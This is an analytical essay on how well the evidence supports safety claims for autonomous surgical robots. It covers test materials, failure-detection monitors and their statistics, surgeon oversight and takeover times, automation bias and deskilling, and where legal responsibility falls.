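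Lu and colleagues count a run as successful if the average deviation from the plan across all six surfaces is at most 1.5 mm, so a run with five cuts off by 1 mm and one off by 4 mm would still pass. The paper is also inconsistent about which cuts were weak. In the text, the weak cuts are the two slanting ones at the front and back of the thigh bone, but the results table shows failures at the back slanting cut and at the shin bone. A visible gap under the shin component supports the table.

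Phantoms allow more trials and make it easier to see where a task fails. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five policies on two three-stage tasks: picking up a needle and passing it to the other arm, and lifting a piece of artificial tissue and cutting it off. The best policy completed 12 of 20 needle trials and 16 of 20 tissue trials. It reached the target every time, and most failures happened at the handover or the cut. Slightly misaligned jaws could flip the needle, and stretching the tissue moved the line where the scissors should cut.

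The best policy differed from the runner-up in how long it followed each planned movement before checking the cameras again. This difference appears to have raised the number of successful trials in the tissue task from 11 to 16, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the two policies were equally good. In the needle task, the best policy succeeded in only one more trial than the runner-up.

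### The studies side by side

| System | Task | Test material | Reported result | Main limit as safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Suturing bowel | Phantoms and live pigs | Comparable to manual keyhole surgery | Markers on the tissue, and a plan chosen by the surgeon |
| SRT-H | Clipping and cutting | 8 excised pig organs | 8 of 8 operations | Exposed tubes, no blood flow or breathing |
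| Toumai with Neuron | Gallbladder removal | 1 live pig | 88% of steps at first attempt | Company's account only |
| ARISE | Injections in the eye | Excised pig eyes and live animals | 100% | A narrow task with little tissue handling |
| Rabbit study | Appendix removal | 4 live rabbits | 3 of 4 operations | Surgeon selected each phase |
| ArthroCut | Six bone cuts | 7 runs on artificial knees | 86% averaged over cuts | Average conceals incomplete operations |
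| Phantom study | Needle and tissue tasks | 20 trials per task | 60% and 80% | Artificial tissue and short tasks |

### From phantom to patient

A phantom is good for finding mechanical and timing errors. If the clip-and-cut robot often misses a rubber tube, it isn't ready for a real duct. Engineers can repeat the test hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. But tests on identical tubes don't show whether the robot can cope with differences in anatomy, and rubber may tear or slip at a different force than a duct would.

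Excised organs vary in shape and are wet, slippery and easy to tear. Tests on them can reveal that a grasper loses its hold or that a policy works only on tubes of a certain thickness. But excised organs can't bleed under pressure and usually lie still, so the robot may perform well even if its clip would leak or its movement would be too slow in a living body.

A live animal adds bleeding, breathing and a heartbeat, and its warm, moist abdomen can fog the lens. If researchers keep the animal alive long enough, they can also see late damage, such as a narrowed duct or tissue that dies slowly after an electrosurgical burn.

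Anatomy can be harder to recognise in patients than in animals bred for research, which are usually young and healthy. A patient's gallbladder may be inflamed, scars from earlier surgery can bind organs in unusual positions, and in obese patients fat can hide the ducts and leave less room for the instruments. These conditions increase the risk of choosing the wrong duct, but the animal experiments described here did not include them.

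A failure in an early test is therefore more informative than a success. A robot that tears excised ducts will probably tear living ones, but one that handles excised ducts gently may still fail when living ducts bleed or move. Teams still need the early tests alongside the later ones, because they can't repeat a rare camera fault on hundreds of live animals.

### Selection and the lack of a common test

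Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of pig organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched. This is reasonable when collecting training data, but in a safety test it could hide a high failure rate. If a robot failed on every excluded organ, its failure rate over all organs would be at least 10%, more than 40 times the laparoscopic injury rate of 0.23%. The developer could exclude such anatomy from the conditions of use, but someone would then have to recognise it in time during each operation.

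In these studies, the developers tested their own systems. They know which camera angle works and when a specimen looks unsuitable, and they may make helpful adjustments without noticing. Zbinden and colleagues list practical obstacles to repeating the results: cable-driven robots differ from one another, the position of the arms and camera is hard to reproduce, and someone has to reset the scene after each trial. Testing in an independent laboratory would help because the setup would be slightly different. Hansen's and Yee's groups have released their recordings, which lets others train policies on the same data but doesn't replace tests on another robot.

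A fair test also needs to compare the system with human assistants. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a useful design for phantom gallbladder operations, in which the same surgeon works with an autonomous assistant and with human assistants at three levels of proficiency. Using the same surgeon makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the assistant. The design does not show whether the results would hold for a surgeon who has never worked with the system.

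Researchers have no common benchmark for which specimens to use or what to count as a success. SRT-H completed 100% of its operations, but with about six corrections over 17 steps, it may have completed as few as 65% of its steps at the first attempt, compared with the 88% that MedBot claims for Toumai. Either robot can therefore look better, depending on the measure. Partly for this reason, Khanna and colleagues want regulators to specify universal metrics. For the clip-and-cut robot, these would have to record wrong-duct errors separately, because a high overall success rate can hide the most important failure.

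## Tests of software that warns of failure during an operation

Run-time monitors check for failures during an operation so that the robot can be stopped in time. A robot that fails in 0.3% of operations would do much less harm if those failures were caught this way. A monitor has no access to the correct movement (if it did, it could be used to control the robot), so it has to rely on indirect signs of trouble.

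### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train several copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting values. The copies tend to agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones. If N networks propose the movements p₁ to p_N, with average p̄, their disagreement is

V = (1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − p̄‖².

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which the research version of the da Vinci robot used five networks to pull pieces of meat into a target shape. The networks were trained only in simulation, on a box-shaped object. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with a good grip and a simple target. It failed in 14 of 15 trials with a poor grip, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a target that required a sequence of different movements.

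The amount of disagreement differed little between successful and failed trials, but it usually fell more sharply over the robot's first step in successful ones. The team used 30 trials to set thresholds on this change, one for position and one for rotation, and then ran 20 trials each on chicken and beef. The robot would have failed in 21 of these 40 trials without help.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Unnecessary requests for help |
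|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| Either | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

Thompson and colleagues report that the monitor raised the success rate from 47.5% to 95%, but the higher figure includes trials that a person finished. With the position threshold, the robot completed 15 of the 40 trials alone and a person finished 23. The same threshold worked badly on a two-armed task, where the monitor requested help in seven of ten trials although only one needed it.

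This monitor decides after the first step, so a person has time to take over early in the operation, but it can't detect trouble that starts later, such as bleeding. The five networks were also trained on the same data, so when a patient's anatomy is missing from that data, all five may choose the same wrong tube and their disagreement would stay small.

### Unfamiliar images and failed forecasts

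A monitor can also measure how far the current camera image is from the training data. Huang and colleagues compared this approach with several others on the same 320 failed and 80 successful runs. An image-distance monitor using the camera on the instrument's wrist detected 61.9% of failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. It caught all 40 failures with simulated blood on the image, but only 1 of 10 with a frozen camera, because a frozen image looks normal.

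The team's own monitor checks whether the image changes as it should. It has learned from successful demonstrations which images can plausibly follow, given four past images and the next four commanded movements. Its network turns random noise into compressed versions of plausible next images. To score a real image, the monitor runs this process backwards. Plausible images lead back to ordinary noise, so values far from zero indicate an implausible image and give a high score.

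This monitor detected 95.6% of failures, also with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, and caught nine of the ten frozen-camera failures. When the team instead scored the same network by its prediction error, it detected 19.7% of failures. A monitor based on disagreement among three policies, adapted from Thompson and colleagues, detected 32.2%.

With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, the forecasting monitor detected 46.2% of failures. It detected all 40 in the tissue-pulling task but only 33 of 120 in the task of placing a ring over a post. Wrist cameras are too bulky for keyhole surgery, so the fixed-camera result may better indicate how well a monitor could work there, although an endoscope can move closer to the tissue.

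Adding the image-distance monitor raised fixed-camera detection to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs. Outside surgery, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise reports that combining specialised detectors for different kinds of failure allows earlier and more reliable intervention than using any one alone.

The forecasting monitor raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds for blood on the image but 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. Scissors moving at 10 mm/s would travel almost 10 mm during the average delay, so this monitor could limit the damage from some failures but would be too late to prevent a wrong cut.

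### Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

All these monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that threshold from past cases. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, describe their work on predicting instrument movements as its first use in surgical guidance. To limit false alarms, engineers proceed as follows:

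1. Collect K successful runs that played no part in training.
2. Give each run a score. Huang and colleagues use the highest score the monitor produced at any point in the run.
3. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate δ, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In a new run, sound the alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

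The method guarantees that a new successful run triggers an alarm with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the new run arises under the same conditions as the K old ones, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among all K + 1 scores. The probability that it is no higher than the k-th smallest old score is therefore k/(K + 1), the formula given in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025).

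Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs and a limit of 5%, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. A twentieth run has a one-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all the others. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that 19 is the smallest number of runs that can support a 5% limit.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of runs that the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true false-alarm rate for a single set. With 19 runs, the true rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 999 runs, it would usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found in experiments that many failure predictors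 tuned this way missed the guaranteed level, even though the average met it.

Limiting false alarms does not limit missed failures, since a monitor that never warns gives no false alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) therefore set the warning threshold using unsafe cases. Their monitor warns unless a new case looks safer than nearly all the known unsafe ones. Limiting missed failures to 1% takes about 100 examples of failure, and a robot that fails in 0.3% of operations would need about 33,000 operations to produce them. With only 30 examples, a monitor of this kind that misses at most 1% of failures must give false alarms in at least 69% of safe cases.

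The method assumes that old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Engineers can produce failures deliberately, but the guarantee then covers only failures of that kind. Induced failures are poor substitutes for natural ones, since Huang and colleagues' monitor missed a much larger share of natural failures than of induced ones.

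Distribution shift breaks the same assumption. Suppose engineers set the clip-and-cut robot's threshold on excised pig organs, which lie still. Breathing in a living patient might push the score above the threshold in most operations. Or the robot might fail in a new way that produces a low score, and the monitor would give no warning.

Staff can detect some shifts by counting false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance of four or more alarms in 20 successful operations is only 1.6%, so that many would suggest that conditions have changed. Luo and colleagues point out that setting a new threshold takes little data. But patients treated before anyone notices the shift have no guarantee, and counting false alarms doesn't reveal shifts that only cause missed failures.

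Even when the guarantee holds for each patient, missed failures can cluster. Luo and colleagues consider such clustering a minor concern for an individual driver but a larger one for a company with a fleet of cars. The larger concern also applies to a hospital that uses one robot for hundreds of patients.

### Detecting surgeons' errors

Some monitors learn from labelled mistakes instead of successful runs. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes one trained on recordings of surgeons sewing with a robot. The monitor combines two seconds of video with written descriptions of surgical movements and typical errors, plus data on the instruments' motion where available. It processes each two-second window in about 36 milliseconds, fast enough for live use.

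The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors detected with the share of warnings that are correct (1 is perfect). The monitor scored 0.760 on laboratory exercises. On eight videos of real operations, it scored 0.746 and classified 62.3% of the windows correctly. For both figures to be right, at least 55% of these windows must have contained an error, compared with about 40% in the whole dataset. A program that warned in every window would therefore have scored at least 0.71, so the monitor's 0.746 is a weak result.

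The errors were also ones that surgeons make, such as grasping the needle at the wrong angle. Roodabeh and colleagues did not test the monitor on a learned policy, which may make mistakes that no surgeon makes.

### Predicting failure in the veins of the brain

Robertshaw and colleagues built a monitor that predicts failures of their catheter robot. They trained the controller, then recorded its successful and failed runs in simulation. They labelled the last 20 control steps of each failed run as dangerous. They then trained a second network on these labels to estimate the probability of failure within the next 20 steps.

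The researchers counted a failure as detected if the estimate reached 50% at least once before the failure. They tested the predictor on two routes, in the vein model used for training and in one not used for training.

| Simulated test | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training anatomy, longer route | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 (2.3%) | 23 steps |
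| Training anatomy, shorter route | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 (0.8%) | 22 steps |
| New anatomy, longer route | 144 of 145 | 7 of 105 (6.7%) | 27 steps |
| New anatomy, shorter route | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 (0.9%) | 22 steps |

The predictor detected 99.3% to 100% of failures, typically 2.9 to 3.6 seconds in advance. It worked well even in the new anatomy, where the controller often failed on the longer route.

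These results may partly reflect how the simulated runs ended. Successful runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average, and the time limit was about 60 seconds. One of the predictor's inputs is the progress of the run. If that input reflects elapsed time and most failed runs ran out of time, the predictor could detect them by how long they lasted. It would then be much less useful for sudden failures, such as a wire piercing a vein.

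In the 20 runs on plastic vein models, the predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs. On the longer route, the average estimate was above 50% for much of the later part of successful runs. On the shorter route, it rose to between 40% and 60%. A threshold that gave few false alarms in simulation would therefore have given many on the physical models. Robertshaw and colleagues suspect the cause is a shift in the wire's motion, the timing or the tracked coordinates.

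The team also linked the predictor to the robot. The system showed a visual warning when the estimated risk reached 50%. If the estimate stayed above 80% for six control steps in a row, the robot withdrew the wire for ten steps.

Robertshaw and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, not a validated safety controller. They ran no matching trials without withdrawal, so nobody can tell whether a run that succeeded after a withdrawal would have succeeded without it. They warn that withdrawal could prolong the procedure, rub the wire repeatedly against the vein wall, or interrupt a recovery from a harmless situation. For now, they want a human operator to switch the function on and supervise it.

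### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the clip-and-cut robot fails in 0.3% of operations, and its monitor detects 99% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful operations. In 10,000 operations, there are 30 failures, of which the monitor detects about 29.7. The 9,970 successful operations produce about 498.5 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

29.7 / (29.7 + 498.5) = 5.6%,

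or about 1 in 18. The next table applies the same calculation to the published monitors. Their rates come from different tasks, so it shows only what such rates would mean for a robot that seldom fails.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Real alarms if 0.3% of operations fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 1 in 10 |
| Robertshaw and colleagues, longer route in new anatomy | 99.3% | 6.7% | 1 in 23 |
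| Thompson and colleagues, position threshold | 90.5% | 21.1% | 1 in 78 |

In Huang and colleagues' test, 306 of 308 alarms were real, because four-fifths of the runs were failures. In an operating theatre, where failures are rarer, most of the same monitor's alarms would be false, and the share of false alarms would rise as the robot improved. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

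The calculation also depends on whether the 5% applies to a whole operation or to each step. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of 17 steps, and the steps are independent, 58% of successful operations will have at least one false alarm. Frequent false alarms can change how clinicians respond to real ones, and if every alarm stops the robot, false alarms also cause many unnecessary takeovers.

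### What a monitor would have to show

A safety argument can rely on the monitor only if its detection rate holds for failures that occur naturally. By the zero-failure formula, showing that it detects at least 99% of them takes 299 failures without a miss, or about 100,000 operations at a failure rate of 0.3%. A developer can instead show a lower detection rate with fewer failures, or induce failures and explain why they resemble natural ones. Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.3% is more practical because it takes 998 successful operations without an alarm.

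The alarm must also come early enough for the surgeon to take over. If the surgeon needs two seconds to do so and the scissors need one second to close on the duct, the alarm must come at least one second before they start to close. The developer should therefore count a late alarm as a missed failure. Huang and colleagues counted any alarm after the failure began as a detection, however late it came.

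These tests have to cover the stated conditions of use, with the same camera and policy version. Retraining the policy can shift the monitor's scores, so the developer would have to set the threshold again and repeat at least some of the tests.

The monitor must also not fail for the same reasons as the policy it checks. If the policy chooses the wrong duct in 0.3% of operations and the monitor misses 1% of these errors, 0.003% of operations involve an undetected wrong choice. But if a tenth of the errors occur because scar tissue makes the main duct look exactly like the cystic duct, and the monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, it misses about 11% of the errors overall. Undetected wrong choices are then about 11 times as common.

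The published monitors share networks, training data or inputs with the policies they check. Huang and colleagues' monitor uses the same image-processing network as the policy and was trained on the same demonstrations. If the robot smoothly closes a clip on the main duct by mistake, the next image may still match the monitor's forecast of a clip closing on a tube. Robertshaw and colleagues' predictor receives the same tracked wire coordinates as the controller, but not the X-ray image or the shape of the veins. In one physical run, the wire entered the wrong vein, and the coordinates alone may not reveal such an error. The team acknowledges that the predictor may also miss failures caused by faulty tracking.

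A developer could reduce the overlap between the monitor's errors and the policy's by training the monitor on data from other hospitals or giving it a different sensor, such as an imaging method that makes bile visible. Separate software isn't enough, because two networks can misidentify the same anatomy. The direct test is to collect cases in which the policy chose the wrong duct, have surgeons confirm the error, and count how many the monitor misses. None of these studies ran this test.

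## Studies of clinicians supervising automated systems

When a monitor misses a wrong choice of duct, the supervising surgeon is the only safeguard left. Thompson and colleagues call it common practice to let a person take over from a learned policy, because the policy's errors can compound. Anyone who relies on surgeons taking over in a safety argument has to show that they can catch the errors in time. Much of the relevant evidence comes from driving, industrial robots and colonoscopy, so they also have to judge how far it applies to surgery.

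### The time a surgeon needs to intervene

To prevent a wrong cut, the surgeon has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene and physically take over. The driving study *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) divides awareness into three levels: perceiving the surroundings, comprehending the current situation and projecting what will happen next. Projection is especially important in surgery because nobody can undo a cut. A surgeon who sees the scissors beside the main duct has to predict whether they will move past it or close on it. Thompson and colleagues see a drawback in leaving the timing to the supervisor, who must watch continuously and predict the robot's next movement accurately.

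An instrument moving at 10 mm/s travels 10 mm during a one-second reaction. With all four stages included, the distance is

d = v × (t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act),

where v is the instrument's speed. Suppose the surgeon needs 0.6 seconds to notice the error, 0.7 to understand it, 0.4 to decide and 0.3 to press a stop button. The scissors travel 20 mm in those two seconds. If the main duct is only 5 mm away, the robot has to approach at 2.5 mm/s or less for the surgeon to stop it in time.

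A slow approach doesn't help once the blades are around the duct, since closing them takes only a moment. The robot could instead pause before it closes a tool. Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot places six clips and makes two cuts, so a three-second pause before each would add 24 seconds to the operation. This delay is short, but it helps only if the surgeon uses it to check the duct.

### Forms of oversight

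A surgeon can approve a plan before the robot starts, or approve each step as it comes up. She can hold down a pedal that must stay pressed for the robot to move, or guide the instrument by hand together with the robot. In the most passive arrangement, she watches with a stop button within reach. The table shows how each arrangement would deal with the three failures of the clip-and-cut robot.

| Form of oversight | Wrong duct | Torn duct | Stop partway through |
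|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Caught if the plan marks the duct and the tissue stays in place | Not caught | Not prevented |
| Approving each step | Caught if the display shows which duct comes next | Not caught once the step has begun | Surgeon can refuse to start a risky step |
| Holding a pedal | Caught only if she notices before the blades close | Sometimes caught, if the tissue visibly stretches | A slipping foot can cause one |
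| Sharing control by hand | Caught if she recognises the duct herself | Caught if she can feel the resistance | Less harmful, because she already holds the controls |
| Watching with a stop button | Caught only if she notices before the blades close | Rarely caught | Pressing the button causes one |

A pedal shortens the last stage of the reaction because the surgeon only has to lift her foot. It doesn't help her notice or understand the error, and after a hundred uneventful operations she may keep pressing it out of habit. Approving each step is better suited to the wrong-duct error because it makes the surgeon look at the duct before an irreversible action. For this to work, the display has to outline the structure the robot is about to cut, because an instruction in words, such as "cut the left tube", is too easy to misunderstand.

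Surgeons also confuse the two ducts. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, cites a 2003 report in which Way and colleagues traced bile duct injuries to the mental shortcuts surgeons use to interpret what they see. Scar tissue that misleads the robot may therefore mislead the surgeon too, in which case her errors overlap with the robot's, as a monitor's can.

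The right amount of supervision also depends on the task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found in two surgical experiments that a simple task, such as a horizontal incision, went best when the robot worked autonomously with minimal supervision. More complex tasks went better when the person was more involved, but they took longer. A designer could therefore let the clip-and-cut robot return to its starting position unattended but require approval for every clip and cut.

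### Handing over when the robot's confidence is low

A robot can also request help when its software calculates that it is likely to fail. Kam, Saeidi and colleagues (2021) tested this on artificial tissue with STAR, the bowel-suturing robot, in *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure*. The vaginal cuff is the opening left at the top of the vagina after a surgeon removes the uterus. STAR placed a stitch by itself when its confidence was high, and otherwise prompted the operator to decide whether to adjust the position.

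STAR placed 85.4% of stitches accurately when it worked alone and 98.1% with 25% human intervention, so the share of misplaced stitches fell from 14.6% to 1.9%. If the 25% refers to stitches, at most about half of the interventions can have prevented a misplaced stitch. Unnecessary requests for help are tolerable in suturing because an adjustment takes little effort. STAR also spaced stitches 1.6 times as consistently as an experienced surgeon working by hand.

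In 94.74% of cases, the software correctly predicted whether a stitch would succeed without help, but a program that always predicted success would have been right about 85% of the time. Still, the method is more systematic than the way researchers helped STAR in 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that they intervened in about 40% of those trials, for instance by holding the thread.

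Confidence-based handover is promising for errors that develop from visible difficulty, such as a stitch position that the camera can't capture clearly. It offers little protection when the robot identifies the wrong duct with high confidence, because the robot doesn't request help. A surgeon who has learned to rely on these requests may also watch less closely the rest of the time.

### How long a takeover takes

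*Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* reports that drivers typically need 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car in non-critical situations, and that critical conditions can prolong this. The exact times don't apply to surgery. Unlike a car on a motorway, a surgical robot can often hold still while the surgeon assesses the situation, but she has to interpret distorted anatomy instead of a road. The wide variation in times is more likely to apply. A developer who designs for the average takeover time will leave too little time for the slowest surgeons.

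*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes a handover experiment on the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, with drivers instead of surgeons. Fifteen people with driving licences controlled a simulated car. The researchers chose the console because it restricts the view of the surroundings. They varied whether the car's alarm was true or false and whether another car was approaching. To measure awareness, they froze the simulation and asked participants about the scene, and they also recorded self-ratings and driving performance.

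In the pilot for this experiment, Takács (2020) had seven people take their heads out of the console and type a text message until an alarm sounded two seconds before the handover. A surgeon who looks up while the robot works would be in a similar position. Two seconds is only slightly longer than the fastest takeover in the range for driving. Takács gave one point for a right answer about the scene, none for "I do not know" and minus one for a wrong answer. This scoring would also suit surgery, because a surgeon who confidently misidentifies a duct is more dangerous than one who knows she can't identify it.

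The closest physical comparison is an industrial robot that tightens bolts. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator stopped the robot and took control through a haptic device, a handle that reproduces the forces on the tool. The takeover took 3 to 10 seconds across 20 trials. Unlike a bolt, a bile duct would keep moving with the patient's breathing during that time.

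These times are long compared with the warnings that monitors give. Robertshaw and colleagues' failure predictor typically gave about three seconds' notice in simulation, and their robot can advance the wire at up to 40 mm/s. If a takeover took ten seconds, the robot could do damage for seven seconds after the predicted failure. The robot therefore has to slow down or stop by itself when the alarm sounds, before the surgeon takes over. The surgeon would still have to deal with a half-finished step, but without the time pressure of a moving instrument.

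### Workload and attention

People tend to report less workload when a robot assists them. In *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024), four people without surgical training teleoperated a robot to pick up and place objects. When the robot helped position the tool, they finished about 13% faster and scored about 27% lower on a standard workload questionnaire. The size of the effect is very uncertain with only four participants, and none had a surgeon's practised hand movements.

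Lowering supervisors' workload doesn't necessarily make them better at watching for other events. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people placed objects with a robot arm while doing a separate monitoring task. They either steered the arm by joystick or supervised it with the help of eye tracking. Supervision reduced the average workload score from 32.5 to 18.3 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 4.5 to 24.1 points), but accuracy and response time on the monitoring task were practically the same.

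Attention is already a problem in teleoperated surgery. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons tend to focus on the console and block out the rest of the operating theatre, especially while they are learning. Collisions between the robot's arms and the bedside assistant are common. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* adds that the surgeon typically sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient and may be slow to realise that the patient is deteriorating.

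When the surgeon controls more of the instruments, the bedside assistants have less to do and may also disengage, according to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*. A learned policy would give the surgeon less to do too, and each person in the room might then rely on someone else to watch the robot.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that it can lead surgeons to accept a wrong recommendation without enough scrutiny, especially when the recommendation is plausible. For example, a system might outline the main bile duct and label it "cystic duct".

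Hashimoto and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a surgeon who has already made up her mind about the anatomy dismisses a correct warning from the software and cuts the main duct. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief. Both cases illustrate how the error could happen, but the researchers give no measured rates, so a developer can't use the cases to estimate how often a surgeon would approve the wrong duct.

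A moderate bias could have a large effect. Suppose the clip-and-cut robot chooses the wrong duct in 0.3% of operations, and a surgeon who examines the anatomy independently catches 90% of these errors. The main duct is then at risk in 0.03% of operations. If the robot's outline on the screen biases her so that she catches only 50%, the figure rises to 0.15%, five times as high and about two-thirds of the laparoscopic injury rate.

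Designers may be able to reduce the bias by having the surgeon mark the duct on the image before the system reveals the robot's choice. The system could then stop if the two differ. Hashimoto and colleagues cite recent evidence that the way software presents its output affects how much users trust it, and therefore how likely they are to verify it. Marking the duct first wouldn't help when the anatomy misleads the surgeon and the software in the same way.

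### Loss of skill after routine use of AI

A surgeon may lose some of the skill needed to take over from a robot and finish an operation if the robot does most of the operating. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced software to detect adenomas in late 2021. The centres switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

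The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without the software (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

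Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on the software might partly explain it (Rogelberg, 2025). But the doctors examined different patients in the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not rule out seasonal changes or other differences between the periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the harm to patients is unclear.

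A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI detection software. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with the adenoma rate. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found growths less often after using AI.

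| | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors in Norway comes largely from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates at the start, performed no more than 25 each in the last phase. The statistical model adjusts for this, which is why the odds ratio is close to 1.

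The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Their odds-ratio intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a drop from about 28% to 24%, is compatible with both. The studies also used different software and measures, and the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal.

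AI may also help beginners learn. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the software was on, though the gain disappeared when the software was removed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies.

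Spotting a polyp resembles recognising a duct, so these studies are relevant to surgeons who use anatomy-recognition software. They are much less relevant to taking over from a robot, because the doctors still steered the camera by hand throughout. A surgeon who only supervises a robot would also get less practice in clipping and cutting, and would rarely practise catching the robot's errors. If the robot chooses the wrong duct in 0.3% of operations, a surgeon who supervises 100 a year would see this about once every three years. She would then have to recognise the error quickly and might have to finish an unusually difficult operation.

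### Responsibility and control

Hashimoto and colleagues, writing for SAGES, hold that the operating surgeon still makes the final decision when assisted by AI. A surgeon can be negligent if she follows a recommendation that a reasonably careful colleague would have recognised as wrong. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. In interviews for *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*, most participants saw the robot as an extension of the surgeon, who was responsible for both its successes and its failures.

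All participants in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the operating. There are also practical reasons to have a surgeon there, who can adapt to unexpected findings. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts confusion about who is in charge when decisions come from an AI model, and a clear leader prevents this. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) points out that greater autonomy doesn't have to remove people from the operation, because they still position the patient and choose the robot's task and path.

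Critics object that passive monitoring makes the surgeon responsible for errors she can't prevent. Cho and colleagues note that surgeons retain full legal and ethical responsibility, but found little research on how surgeons can check such systems. If the scissors close before the surgeon can react, her duty to supervise doesn't protect the patient. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that cognitive biases can defeat the oversight these systems depend on. They illustrate this with a bile duct injury that results from a chain of failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon.

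The law can divide liability along that chain. Developers may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users of known limits, and hospitals for using a system they did not vet. Suppliers can shift some of the risk to the hospital by contract, though. It seems fair to hold a surgeon responsible for approving a duct on a clear image with time to check it, but much harder to justify blaming her for a movement she had no realistic chance of stopping.

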